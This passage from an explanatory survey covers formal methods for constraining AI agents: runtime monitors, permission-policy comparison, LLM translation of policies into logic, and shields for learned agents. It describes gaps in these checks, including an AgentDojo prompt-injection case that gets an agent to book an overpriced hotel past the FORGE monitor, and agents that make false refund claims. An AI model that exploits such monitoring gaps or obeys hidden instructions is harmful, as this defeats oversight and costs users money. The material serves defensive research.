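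This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes satisfy it. Transactions fit because the run so far satisfies the property each time one finishes. A rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed doesn't fit if the program may always open a new resource before closing the last one. Each resource gets closed, but after the first step at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release what it has held back.

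For agents, the harder problem is that many actions can't be held back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, where the monitor can't see the reply before deciding whether to send the message. Tether can hold back changes to files because it controls the file system, but it couldn't hold back a phone call.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

While an agent is still running, "satisfied" and "violated" aren't enough to describe where a rule stands. Runtime monitors often use three verdicts: true whatever happens next, false whatever happens next, and undecided. Here is how three rules develop during a short session:

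| Action | List the directory before writing | Never send email | Read back every file after writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List directory | true | undecided | undecided |
| Write report | true | undecided | undecided |
| Email report | true | false | undecided |
| Read report | true | false | undecided |
| Write report again | true | false | undecided |
| Session ends | true | false | false |

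A monitor that blocked calls could have stopped the email, since that call would have changed the verdict to false. The third rule fails only because the session ends before the agent rereads the report.

ContrAgent also uses three verdicts, but defines them differently because each of its contracts pairs a requirement on the agent with an assumption about its environment. The verdict is FAIL if the agent has permanently violated the requirement, and IDLE if the assumption has permanently failed, so that the contract no longer binds the agent. Otherwise the verdict is ACTIVE, even if the agent has already met the requirement. When the session ends, ContrAgent settles any obligation that is still open, so a missing response becomes a FAIL. Xiao and colleagues prove that blocking during a session and grading afterwards find the same violations if the requirement is a safety property and the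 assumption holds. For other requirements, an agent can pass every check during the session and still fail at the end.

A finite plan makes liveness much easier to handle, because "eventually" means "before the plan ends", which a verifier can check on every path. This is one benefit of Soteria's ban on loops. But the proof doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the plan. The system could crash after writing the file and before reading it back.

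Dantas and colleagues use this finite reading in their survey, defining a plan as a finite sequence of actions and a "safety property" as any temporal-logic formula that the resulting trace must satisfy. By that definition, the read-back rule is also a safety property, so a claim in this literature that a tool "enforces safety properties" may cover more or less than it would under Schneider's theorem.

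### Comparing two sets of permissions

Some questions have a formal answer before there is any plan to check. A long-running agent may repeatedly ask for new permissions, and whoever approves them needs to know what each change would allow. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, to policies in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. The basic question is whether the proposed policy allows anything that the old one did not:

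```
Is there a request x such that  new(x) and not old(x) ?
```

If the old policy already allows every request that the new one allows, the new policy adds no permissions. Otherwise, the solver can produce a request that only the new policy allows. Suppose the old policy allows an agent to read any page on one server, and the new one allows any request to that server under `/reports/`. A request that writes to `/reports/` satisfies the new policy but not the old one, so the solver returns it as a counterexample, even though the new policy covers fewer pages. A test suite would catch this only if somebody had thought to include such a request.

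Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar tool that checks whether two rules are equivalent, meaning that each contains the other. The example is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. If an agent simplifies the rule and drops a pair of brackets, the production condition may apply only to port 80, leaving 443 open everywhere.

These questions can be settled automatically if the policy language is simple enough. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this as a reason for adopting Cedar. Comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that some procedure always gives a correct yes or no. OpenShell still lists rules about the order of events as future work. For now, a containment check treats each request separately. It can't show that permission to read the inventory and permission to upload reports are dangerous together, or determine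 whether the old policy was good.

### What resists formal statement

All of these rules refer to things a program can observe or compute, such as calls, arguments, labels and times. A program can't observe intent this way. For example, the airline agent that upgraded a ticket in order to cancel it made the same two calls as an agent whose passenger wanted business class and then fell ill. Deception is hard to formalize because it depends on what a message means and whether it is true. Proportionality requires judgement, since $100 may be fair compensation for a missed connection but far too much for a late snack.

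The content of files raises the same problem. Sistla and colleagues set aside "purely semantic attacks", which break no rule about the flow of data. In their view, no formal guardrail can prevent these attacks without making the agent less useful. A coding agent that puts a subtle error into a program can make the same system calls as one that writes the program correctly.

One answer is to find a checkable rule that stands in for the real concern. ContrAgent can match patterns in what the model writes, so a rule against one kind of false statement might be:

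```
always ( agent writes "refund issued" → a refund call succeeded earlier )
```

A cap on compensation can stand in for proportionality in the same way. Such proxies work best when they limit what the agent can do, whatever its reasons. If a clauz3 contract guarantees that a program will email only Bob, the user doesn't have to work out why the agent is sending email, because a manipulative message could reach nobody else. For information flow, a proxy can even give a full guarantee. The monitors that Schneider describes enforce a stricter rule, and any run that obeys it is free of leaks, so they may reject some safe runs but won't miss a leak.

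The objection is that most proxies leave out the part of the property that matters. An agent that writes "your money is on its way" has told the same lie without matching the pattern, and a $100 cap still allows $100 for the late snack. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality are each a substantial difficulty. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* points out that even today's drones come without proofs that they can't crash or cause harm, and argues that such proofs would be so valuable that we would already know of examples if they were practical. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that some criticisms of this sort misunderstand the original proposals, but accepts that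 others reflect real disagreement.

The objection is much stronger for some concerns than for others. People can often accept a stricter rule for keeping secret data from outsiders. For deception, the nearest equivalent might be to let the agent send only approved templates, with the blanks filled in from tool results. The agent could still mislead a customer by choosing the wrong template, and the customer would lose most of the benefit of talking to a language model.

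## How often does a formal specification say what people meant?

Before a verifier can check a plan against an English policy, somebody has to translate the policy into formulas, and the translation can be wrong. The best language models of 2026 translate short, unambiguous sentences correctly more than 90% of the time. Researchers know much less about how accurately they translate long policies with many exceptions, because hardly any of these come with a correct formula to compare against.

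### From a sentence to a formula

Experts can write the formulas by hand, as He and colleagues did for Soteria, though they later had to correct some of them. An LLM can also write a formula, given the sentence and a list of facts the formula may mention, such as "refund" and "approval". As a compromise, an LLM can draft the formulas and people can check them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon service that works this way. LLMs translate a policy into logic, with optional guidance from people, and the service then checks English statements against the result.

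All three methods can produce a formula that is well formed and wrong. Take the sentence "A manager must approve any refund over $100 before the agent issues it." A correct version is:

```
for every refund(r, amount) with amount > 100
    there is an earlier approval(r)
```

Each row of this table makes one small change to it:

| Changed version | What it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|
| There is an approval(r) at any time | The agent pays out $500 on Monday and the manager approves it on Tuesday |
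| There is an earlier approval of any refund | The manager approves Ann's refund and the agent pays Bob's |
| The rule applies when amount < 100 | The agent pays out $500 with no approval |
| Every approval(r) has a later refund(r) | The agent pays out $500 with no approval, as long as it also pays every refund that was approved |

All four versions parse, and an agent can satisfy or violate each one, so routine checks find nothing wrong. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) lists the same kinds of error, including a changed comparison, a reversed implication and a wrong variable. In every case, the solver's answer is correct for the formula it receives.

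A formula can also contain a condition that never holds. In an example from *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a model had to formalise the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45), and it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim becomes provable. Policy rules can have a similar problem. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), which describes a runtime monitor called FORGE, warns that a rule based on a wrong assumption about a tool's output may never match anything. The system gives no error message when this happens.

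Sometimes the English instruction is ambiguous. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, discuss an instruction telling a robot to go first to one place, then proceed to another and stay there. The benchmark's reference formula allows the robot to pass through the second place on its way to the first, but Saha and colleagues think the word "first" rules this out. Better logic can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what the instruction's writer wanted.

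### Translation accuracy from 2024 to 2026

The best-known figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which gave models an English description of a planning problem and the PDDL file that defines the actions. The models had to write the matching problem file, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Many different files can express the same problem, so the paper introduces an algorithm that fills in every fact the goal implies and then tests whether two files have the same structure.

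Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Almost 70% were therefore solvable but didn't match the description. The best fine-tuned model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, described the right problem in 34.2% of cases. Some of the models' errors came more from a repeated pattern than from misinterpreting the description, since they kept declaring object types in domains that don't use them.

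Dantas and colleagues still cite these percentages as evidence that specification is the bottleneck, but newer models score higher. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a sample of 60 Planetarium problems. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7%, which rose to 100% after a repair loop. The sample wasn't especially easy, since the smaller GPT-4.1-mini got only 18.3% right on the first attempt.

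For PDDL with durations and quantities, the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference in only 7% to 25% of cases, although 93% to 100% passed every check in the pipeline. The comparison requires the same facts and objective, such as minimising fuel, so it counts a file that expresses the task in another valid way as a mismatch. The true accuracy may be much higher than 25%, but this test can't measure it.

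*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether generated problems can be solved, which is easier to achieve than matching what people meant. Among the files that parsed, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the solvable share from 9.7% to 80.1%, and feedback from a planner raised it to 80.7%. But the planner's feedback only pushes the model towards a problem that has a solution. In one example, a delivery problem lacks a connection between two places, and the feedback leads the model to add it. That repair is correct if the description mentions the road, but if the road is closed, the unsolvable version was accurate. Jiang and colleagues also compared the resulting plans with plans for the reference problems and found 81.2% agreement, but two different problems can have the same plan.

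How accurately systems translate rules about the order of events depends heavily on the text's length and clarity. Saha and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from two benchmarks, and their system, NeuroSTAR, translated 96.4% and 100% of the remaining sentences correctly. With the ambiguous cases included, it translated 87.8% and 75.8% correctly. Sentences in the first benchmark average nine words, while sections of Virginia's driving code average 273. When four LLM configurations translated the same text, all four agreed on 86.7% of the benchmark sentences but only 25% of the laws. Some recent systems still produce well-formed formulas that often have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its formulas were well formed but 27.8% matched the reference, though it compared itself only with older models such as GPT-4o.

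*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta et al., 2026) covers translation into a logic for stating what an agent or group can bring about whatever the others do. The best fine-tuned model scored 84% and the best proprietary model 86%, a statistical tie. An LLM judge assigned these scores, so they include the judge's mistakes.

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the formula behind it is correct. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* used GPT-5 to translate for NuSMV, using Kripke structures (graphs of states and transitions) and LTL. The verdicts were right 95.89% of the time, excluding the 6.87% of cases that ended without one. In several cases, however, GPT-5's formal model passed verification without fully capturing the plan's intent. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.59% of the time. On this test the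 translation step added errors, but it also produced a formal model that others could inspect.

Bayless and colleagues report more than 99% "soundness" for the Amazon service, which is a rate measured on benchmarks rather than a proven property of the service.

### Catching a wrong translation

One remedy is to translate the same sentence several times and use a solver to check which translations are equivalent, as it can for two sets of permissions. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) groups ten translations this way. If most fall into one group, that group is probably right. If they are spread evenly, the largest group is unreliable, so the method either merges the two leading versions or discards the example.

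Disagreement between translations can also prompt a question to the person who wrote the policy. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats conflicting formulas for one requirement as a sign that the requirement is ambiguous. For the refund rule, the question might be, "The agent paid on Monday and the manager approved on Tuesday. Is that allowed?" A manager can answer this without knowing any logic. But if all the translations leave out "before", the solver will find them equivalent and no one will ask the question. Saha and colleagues accept this risk in NeuroSTAR because they found that the models were much more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one.

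*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a checker that uses a grammar, rather than a language model, to derive the possible readings of a sentence. It certifies a formula that is equivalent to at least one of them. The guarantee assumes that every derived reading is legitimate, and even then it doesn't identify the intended one. Aruta and colleagues give the example "Every agent can prevent a breach". This can mean that each agent can prevent some breach, perhaps a different one for each agent, or that every agent can prevent the same breach. If the grammar yields both readings, a formula for either would pass, whichever the writer meant.

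Test traces are concrete sessions used to check a formula. NeuroSTAR turns each candidate formula into an automaton, extracts sessions that some candidates accept and others reject, and uses an LLM judge to decide which ones the English allows. The driving laws had no reference formulas, so people did the final check. For each law, they looked at one of the shortest sessions that violated the formula and decided whether it also broke the law. The session broke the law for 89 of 106 laws (83.9%). This is a weak test because a formula can classify one session correctly and many others incorrectly.

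Palumbo and colleagues show that a small set of traces can mislead. They had an LLM translate the airline policy five times, and revised each version until it agreed with an LLM judge on every decision in the recorded sessions. They then tried the five versions on three new tasks. Two versions did as well as a hand-written policy, but on one task two others blocked legitimate cancellations in seven of ten trials. The main mistake was to require an approved reason for every cancellation, when the airline requires one only from passengers who rely on their insurance. The recorded sessions contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge had labelled all three as violations, so a rule that forbade every cancellation would have passed the same test.

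The same pipeline also reviews coverage clause by clause. An LLM splits the policy into numbered requirements, and every rule must be labeled with the requirement it implements, so a requirement without a rule is easy to spot. To check what each rule means, a model that can't see the original text describes the rule in English, and the pipeline compares this description with the requirement. The faulty cancellation rule passed these checks too.

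### A wrong rule and a missing rule

A specification can have wrong rules, which are formulas that don't match the requirements they came from, and missing rules, which are requirements that have no formula. Checking the formulas can reveal only wrong rules, because a missing rule has no formula to check. If someone deletes the flown-flights rule from the airline's specification, every remaining formula is still a correct translation of its clause. A verifier could then accept, with a valid proof, a plan that cancels a partly flown trip.

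The logic of this is simple. Suppose a specification has three rules and someone leaves out the second:

```
Complete:     R1 and R2 and R3
Incomplete:   R1 and R3
```

Every session that satisfies the complete version also satisfies the incomplete one, so testing with sessions that the agent should be allowed to complete will never expose a missing prohibition. To expose one, somebody has to think of a session that the agent should not be allowed to complete. Only a legitimate session can expose an overly strict rule, like the one for cancellations, so a useful test set needs both kinds of session.

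Omissions can also occur inside a rule. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that models sometimes omit part of a statement. A reviewer can find these omissions by comparing the formula with its sentence, but has to search the document for clauses that have no formula at all.

Neither comparison helps if nobody wrote the requirement down. Palumbo and colleagues left a requirement out of one of their own policies when they tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. A user asked for a hotel on certain dates and set a price limit, but the hidden instruction told the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. FORGE allowed the booking because the dates matched the user's request, the hotel was in a trusted catalogue, and the policy had no rule about price. This happened in three runs, and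 the researchers discovered the gap only when they went through the successful attacks by hand.

### When the translator and the checker are both language models

In many of these pipelines, an LLM writes the formula and an LLM decides whether it is right. Palumbo and colleagues used the same model for both jobs, and they point out that if the translator and judge misread a sentence in the same way, they will not disagree. Using a different model as judge should reduce this risk, but two models may still share a misreading.

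The available figures for LLM checkers aren't reassuring. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to write PDDL files and to criticise them, then inspected 24 of the files themselves. The critic agreed with the researchers on 13. It rejected 8 of the 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of program specifications in which LLM judges missed a quarter of the failures.

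More capable models aren't necessarily better judges. Aruta and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, agreed best with human experts, while the strongest proprietary models were the least reliable. Those models rejected too many correct formulas that were written differently from the reference. Rejecting a correct formula is safer than accepting a wrong one, but people then have to review the rejected formulas.

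A solver can't decide whether a specification says what people meant, because it only compares formulas with other formulas. Someone responsible for the policy has to decide. This used to be part of a much larger job. Tolmach and Klaus mention seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code with a machine-checked proof of correctness, which took years of expert work on the specification. AI can now write much of the proof, but people still have to make sure that the specification is right.

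LLMs and solvers can make this easier by finding the cases that need a decision. Saha and colleagues found that comparing a formula with a 273-word law took people too long, so they had them judge single sessions instead. Two people judged each session, and a third decided if they disagreed. People also make mistakes, even in reference answers. Before testing NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues removed 18 sentence-formula pairs (5.7%) from the four benchmarks because the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces.

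## How does a shield keep a learned agent within safe actions?

A shield permits an agent only actions after which the agent can still avoid breaking the rules, whatever the environment does next. Engineers compute the shield from a specification and a model of the environment. Like a monitor for tool calls, it checks one action at a time, but it also accounts for what could happen afterward. Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties for its actions.

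### A robot near an edge

Suppose a robot is driving towards the edge of a platform with *d* free cells ahead of it. Its speed *v* is 0, 1 or 2. At each step it changes *v* by at most 1, then moves *v* cells. It must never go over the edge.

At *d* = 2 and *v* = 2, the robot can keep its speed and move two cells. This breaks no rule, so a check of the next step alone allows it. But the robot would then be on the last cell (*d* = 0) at speed 2. It could slow only to 1, which would take it over the edge. A shield forbids the move, so the robot must slow to 1 immediately. It then has one free cell and can stop on the following step.

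To find every safe state, work out how far the robot travels if it brakes as hard as it can. From speed *v* it moves *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on:

```
(v − 1) + (v − 2) + ... + 1 + 0  =  v(v − 1)/2
```

The robot can therefore stay on the platform forever exactly when *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2, because it then has enough room to brake to a halt and stand still. With less room, it falls even if it brakes at every step, and any other choice carries it further. The formula gives 0 for speeds 0 and 1, and 1 for speed 2, so *d* = 0, *v* = 2 is the only state on the platform from which the robot must fall.

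If the robot picks a new speed *w*, it has *d* − *w* free cells left, and the new state is safe only if *d* − *w* ≥ *w*(*w* − 1)/2. This simplifies to *d* ≥ *w*(*w* + 1)/2, so the shield permits speed 1 only when there is at least one free cell and speed 2 only when there are at least three.

| Free cells, speed | New speeds a one-step check allows | New speeds the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 3, *v* = 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
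| *d* = 2, *v* = 2 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| *d* = 2, *v* = 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| *d* = 1, *v* = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *d* = 0, *v* = 2 | none | none |

The difference grows quickly with speed. A faster robot needs 55 free cells to choose speed 10 safely, but a one-step check would allow that speed with only 10.

### Building a shield from a rule

The robot's world is fully predictable, so a little algebra is enough. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give a general method that also works when the environment can respond in several ways. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or overflow. The agent opens and closes a valve, and after each change the valve has to keep its new position for at least three seconds. The agent's goal is to save energy, and it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. The method has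 six steps:

1. Turn the rule into a safety automaton, which moves to an error state when a run breaks the rule. The tank's automaton has to keep track of how recently the valve moved.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, called an abstraction. For the tank, it states that between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. It can be coarse, but it must allow everything the real tank can do.
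3. Combine the two, so that each state records both where the rule stands and what the environment is doing. The combined tank model has 602 states.
4. Treat the result as a game. At each turn the environment picks an observation, such as the new water level, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the run breaks the rule. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the system wins automatically.
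5. Find the states from which the system can avoid losing for ever. Start with all states that break no rule. Delete every state in which some observation leaves the system no action that leads back into the set, and repeat until there is nothing more to delete.
6. In each remaining state, permit exactly the actions that lead to another remaining state.

For the robot, step 5 deletes *d* = 0, *v* = 2 in the first round and then stops. For the tank, the finished shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank.

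Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent using such a shield, if it starts in a safe state, always has at least one permitted action and never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction, in which that action could lead to a violation that no later choice would prevent. The shield is therefore sound and complete for single actions, relative to the abstraction.

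### Filtering the options or correcting the choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In preemptive shielding, the shield removes the unsafe actions and the agent picks from the rest. In post-posed shielding, the agent picks from all actions and the shield replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Preemptive shielding requires an agent that can accept a changing list of options. Post-posed shielding works even with a finished agent that can't be modified, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

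An agent whose actions the shield corrects can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding another moving robot. The only version that found the best route ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can penalise the agent's original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, and even penalties don't guarantee that it will avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training.

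Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens if someone removes it. They trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player can win by making the other snake crash. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one:

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
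|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive, with penalties for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

All four agents do about equally well with a shield, but without one, the agent that learned from its own crashes does best. Penalties for blocked actions narrow the gap but don't eliminate it. Training a physical robot without a shield may be too dangerous, so in practice the shield should be a permanent part of the system.

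### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car driving around a block, the water tank, and the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Computing a shield took at most two seconds in the cases where they report a time. The shielded agents broke no safety rules in any of these settings, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training.

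The lack of violations was expected because the shields for the grid worlds used exact models of them. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both reached the best policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score. These results suggest that blocking actions need not slow learning, at least in small simulated worlds.

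### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In a crowded warehouse this may rule out almost every move. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead use a model that gives a probability for each outcome of an action, known as a Markov decision process. They calculate the risk of each action on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and permit an action *a* if

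```
δ × risk(a)  ≤  lowest risk of any available action
```

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action carries a 1% risk and δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 2%. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck.

They tested this on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots while ghosts chase them. The ghosts' behaviour came from a model learned in smaller mazes, which assumed that a ghost responds to the player's rough direction and distance rather than exact position. During 300 training games with one ghost in a small maze, the agent won 84% with the shield and 4% without. It won 40% and 4% with two ghosts, and 7% and 1% with three. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent never won either way, but its average score was higher with the shield.

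Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor results against three and four ghosts to the shield's ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. A limited horizon can fail in the same way as the one-step check. Suppose the robot near the edge has a top speed of 10 and 45 free cells ahead. If it chooses speed 10 and then brakes, it covers 40 cells in the first five steps. A shield with a five-step horizon therefore permits the choice, even though the robot goes over the edge on the seventh step.

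A deeper problem with limiting risk one action at a time is that small risks add up. An agent that takes a 2% risk of crashing at every step may be very likely to crash eventually. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that the shields used by Jansen and colleagues don't guarantee any limit on the overall risk. They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit and still allow every agent that stays within it.

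In their counterexample, a robot ends up in the left or the right corridor with equal probability. In each corridor it can make a safe move or one that certainly causes a crash, and the overall risk of a crash must not exceed 50%. An agent that would crash in only one corridor is therefore acceptable, but one that would crash in both is not. If the agent chooses the crashing move in the left corridor, whether this is acceptable depends on what it would have done in the right one, which the shield can't observe. If the shield permits the crashing move in both corridors, the overall risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the move in either one, it interferes with an acceptable agent.

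Heck and colleagues give up some permissiveness to keep the guarantee. Their method starts from a classical shield and goes through recorded choices one at a time, permitting each only if the worst agent the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. In the corridor example, it would permit the crash on whichever side came up first and block it on the other. In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit on crash risk, a reward-seeking agent had a 24% risk with no shield. A shield that limited the risk of each action separately permitted everything, so the risk stayed at 24%. A classical shield cut the risk to zero but permitted only 21% of the agent's choices. The new shield permitted 66%, with a risk of 20%. The method requires the full model, including every probability.

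### Computing or learning the shield during operation

Precomputing a shield for every state can take a long time, about six hours for the largest PAC-MAN maze. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute their shield during a game of Snake. While the snake travels down a corridor, the shield works out the risk of each turning at the next junction. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in every case measured. When the shield looked 15 steps ahead, a simple agent won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for one without a shield. The shielded agent never lost through a collision during training.

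This approach still needs a model of how the opponent chooses its path, and the computing time grows exponentially with the horizon. There is also no upper limit on how long one calculation may take, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only if the agent can safely wait for the answer, which a robot moving towards an edge at speed 2 cannot do.

If no model of the environment is available, the system can learn one while the agent trains. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build an automaton from the agent's recorded experience, merge situations in which the same actions led to the same results, and periodically recompute the shield. After one crash, the shield can block similar actions in situations it treats as equivalent. The method assumes that the same actions by the agent and its surroundings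 always have the same result.

Waga and colleagues ran seven simulated tasks 30 times each, comparing their shield with no shield and with an earlier method that also learns its model. Their shield had the fewest training episodes with unwanted behaviour on all seven tasks. Compared with no shield, it reduced the number of these episodes by about 77% on a car-racing task, but only from 6,996 to 5,623 on a grid shared with another robot. The shield treats untried actions as safe because otherwise the agent could not explore, so the agent usually has to make a new kind of mistake before the shield can block it. Waga and colleagues claim safety only in the limit, after the agent has explored enough for the learned model to be right.

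*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes more than this but less than a full model. The designer knows which outcomes each action can have, and the system estimates how likely they are. Some of these estimates are ranges. Suppose the data show that an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. As data accumulate, the range narrows and the cautious shield becomes less restrictive. But if the shield is too strict at first, the agent may never collect the data needed.

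### A robot that takes orders in English

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applied a shield to a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a language model. A person or a second LLM gives an instruction such as "Trot slowly and turn left", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates it into a string of 17 bits. The bits encode the gait, a speed from 0 to 15, which feet touch the ground, and whether to turn, crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances.

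The specification is in LTL over bitvectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits that a formula can treat as numbers. This makes it possible to write rules such as:

```
always ( terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3 )
always ( battery < 2 → jump = 0 )
```

If the language model requests a gallop on a steep slope, the shield replaces the unsafe command, preserving the original intent where possible. The shield's design treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any readings within stated bounds. Ordinary LTL would require writing out each comparison bit by bit. Because the bit strings have a fixed length, the number of combinations is finite, so a program can always determine whether a shield exists.

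Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four versions of the robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. Without the shield, they counted 495 violations when a person gave the instructions and 560 when an LLM did. Violations with the LLM fell to 356 when it received explanations of the corrections. With the shield, there were no violations in any of the three set-ups.

As in the earliest experiments, the zeros follow largely from the design. Rodríguez and Sánchez assume, among other things, that the slope changes by at most two units per step, and their simulator generated slopes that obeyed this limit. The simulator also supplied the terrain type directly, so the shield never had to handle camera errors such as mistaking ice for gravel. The experiment shows that a shield can correct an LLM's commands in a world that matches the shield's model. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the work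 as a first step and are now working on a physical robot.

### A simple controller in reserve

A designer can also keep a system safe without computing every safe action. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, unverifiable controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller normally runs the system. A switch monitors the state and gives the simple controller control just before the system would leave the region from which that controller can keep it safe.

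For the robot near the edge, the simple controller could be "brake as hard as possible". It keeps the robot safe whenever *d* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2, which here is the same region that the shield uses. The two methods differ in how they respond to an unsafe choice. Suppose that at *d* = 2 and *v* = 1, the agent chooses to speed up to 2. Simplex brakes to 0, while a shield rules out only speed 2, so the agent can still choose 1. Könighofer and colleagues also note that shields interfere less because they leave the agent any safe action. The advantage of Simplex is that it requires a proof about one simple controller instead of the solution to a game. If that controller brakes poorly, it can keep the robot safe only in a smaller region, so Simplex switches to it earlier.

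The best-known system in service that works this way is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When waiting any longer would leave too little room to recover, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard, and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn.

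The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The second requirement corresponds to minimal interference in a shield. However, the unverified controller in an F-16 is the pilot, so the aircraft's record supports the architecture but provides little evidence about learned agents. The system also depends on a model, made up of the map and the predicted flight path, and can't avoid an obstacle that is missing from the map.

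### Is the model good enough, and small enough?

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. If the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, the guarantee fails, as Soteria's proofs do when a tool violates its contract.

For the robot near the edge, the safe actions depend on what the model assumes about the floor and brakes. Suppose the floor may be wet and the brakes may fail once, leaving the speed unchanged for a step. At *d* = 2 and *v* = 2, a shield built for a dry floor slows the robot to 1. If the brakes fail, the robot moves two cells instead and goes over the edge on the next step. A shield that allows for one failure needs *v* more cells, or *v*(*v* + 1)/2 in total, so it would have slowed the robot earlier. If the model allows any number of brake failures, only a stationary robot is safe, and the shield will never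 let it start. All three shields are correct for their own models, so choosing between the models requires knowledge of floors and brakes.

Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable. If an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, a shield needs some description of that environment to identify unsafe actions. But the description can leave out a great deal. The tank's abstraction contains nothing about energy, and the Seaquest shield uses only the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers on board.

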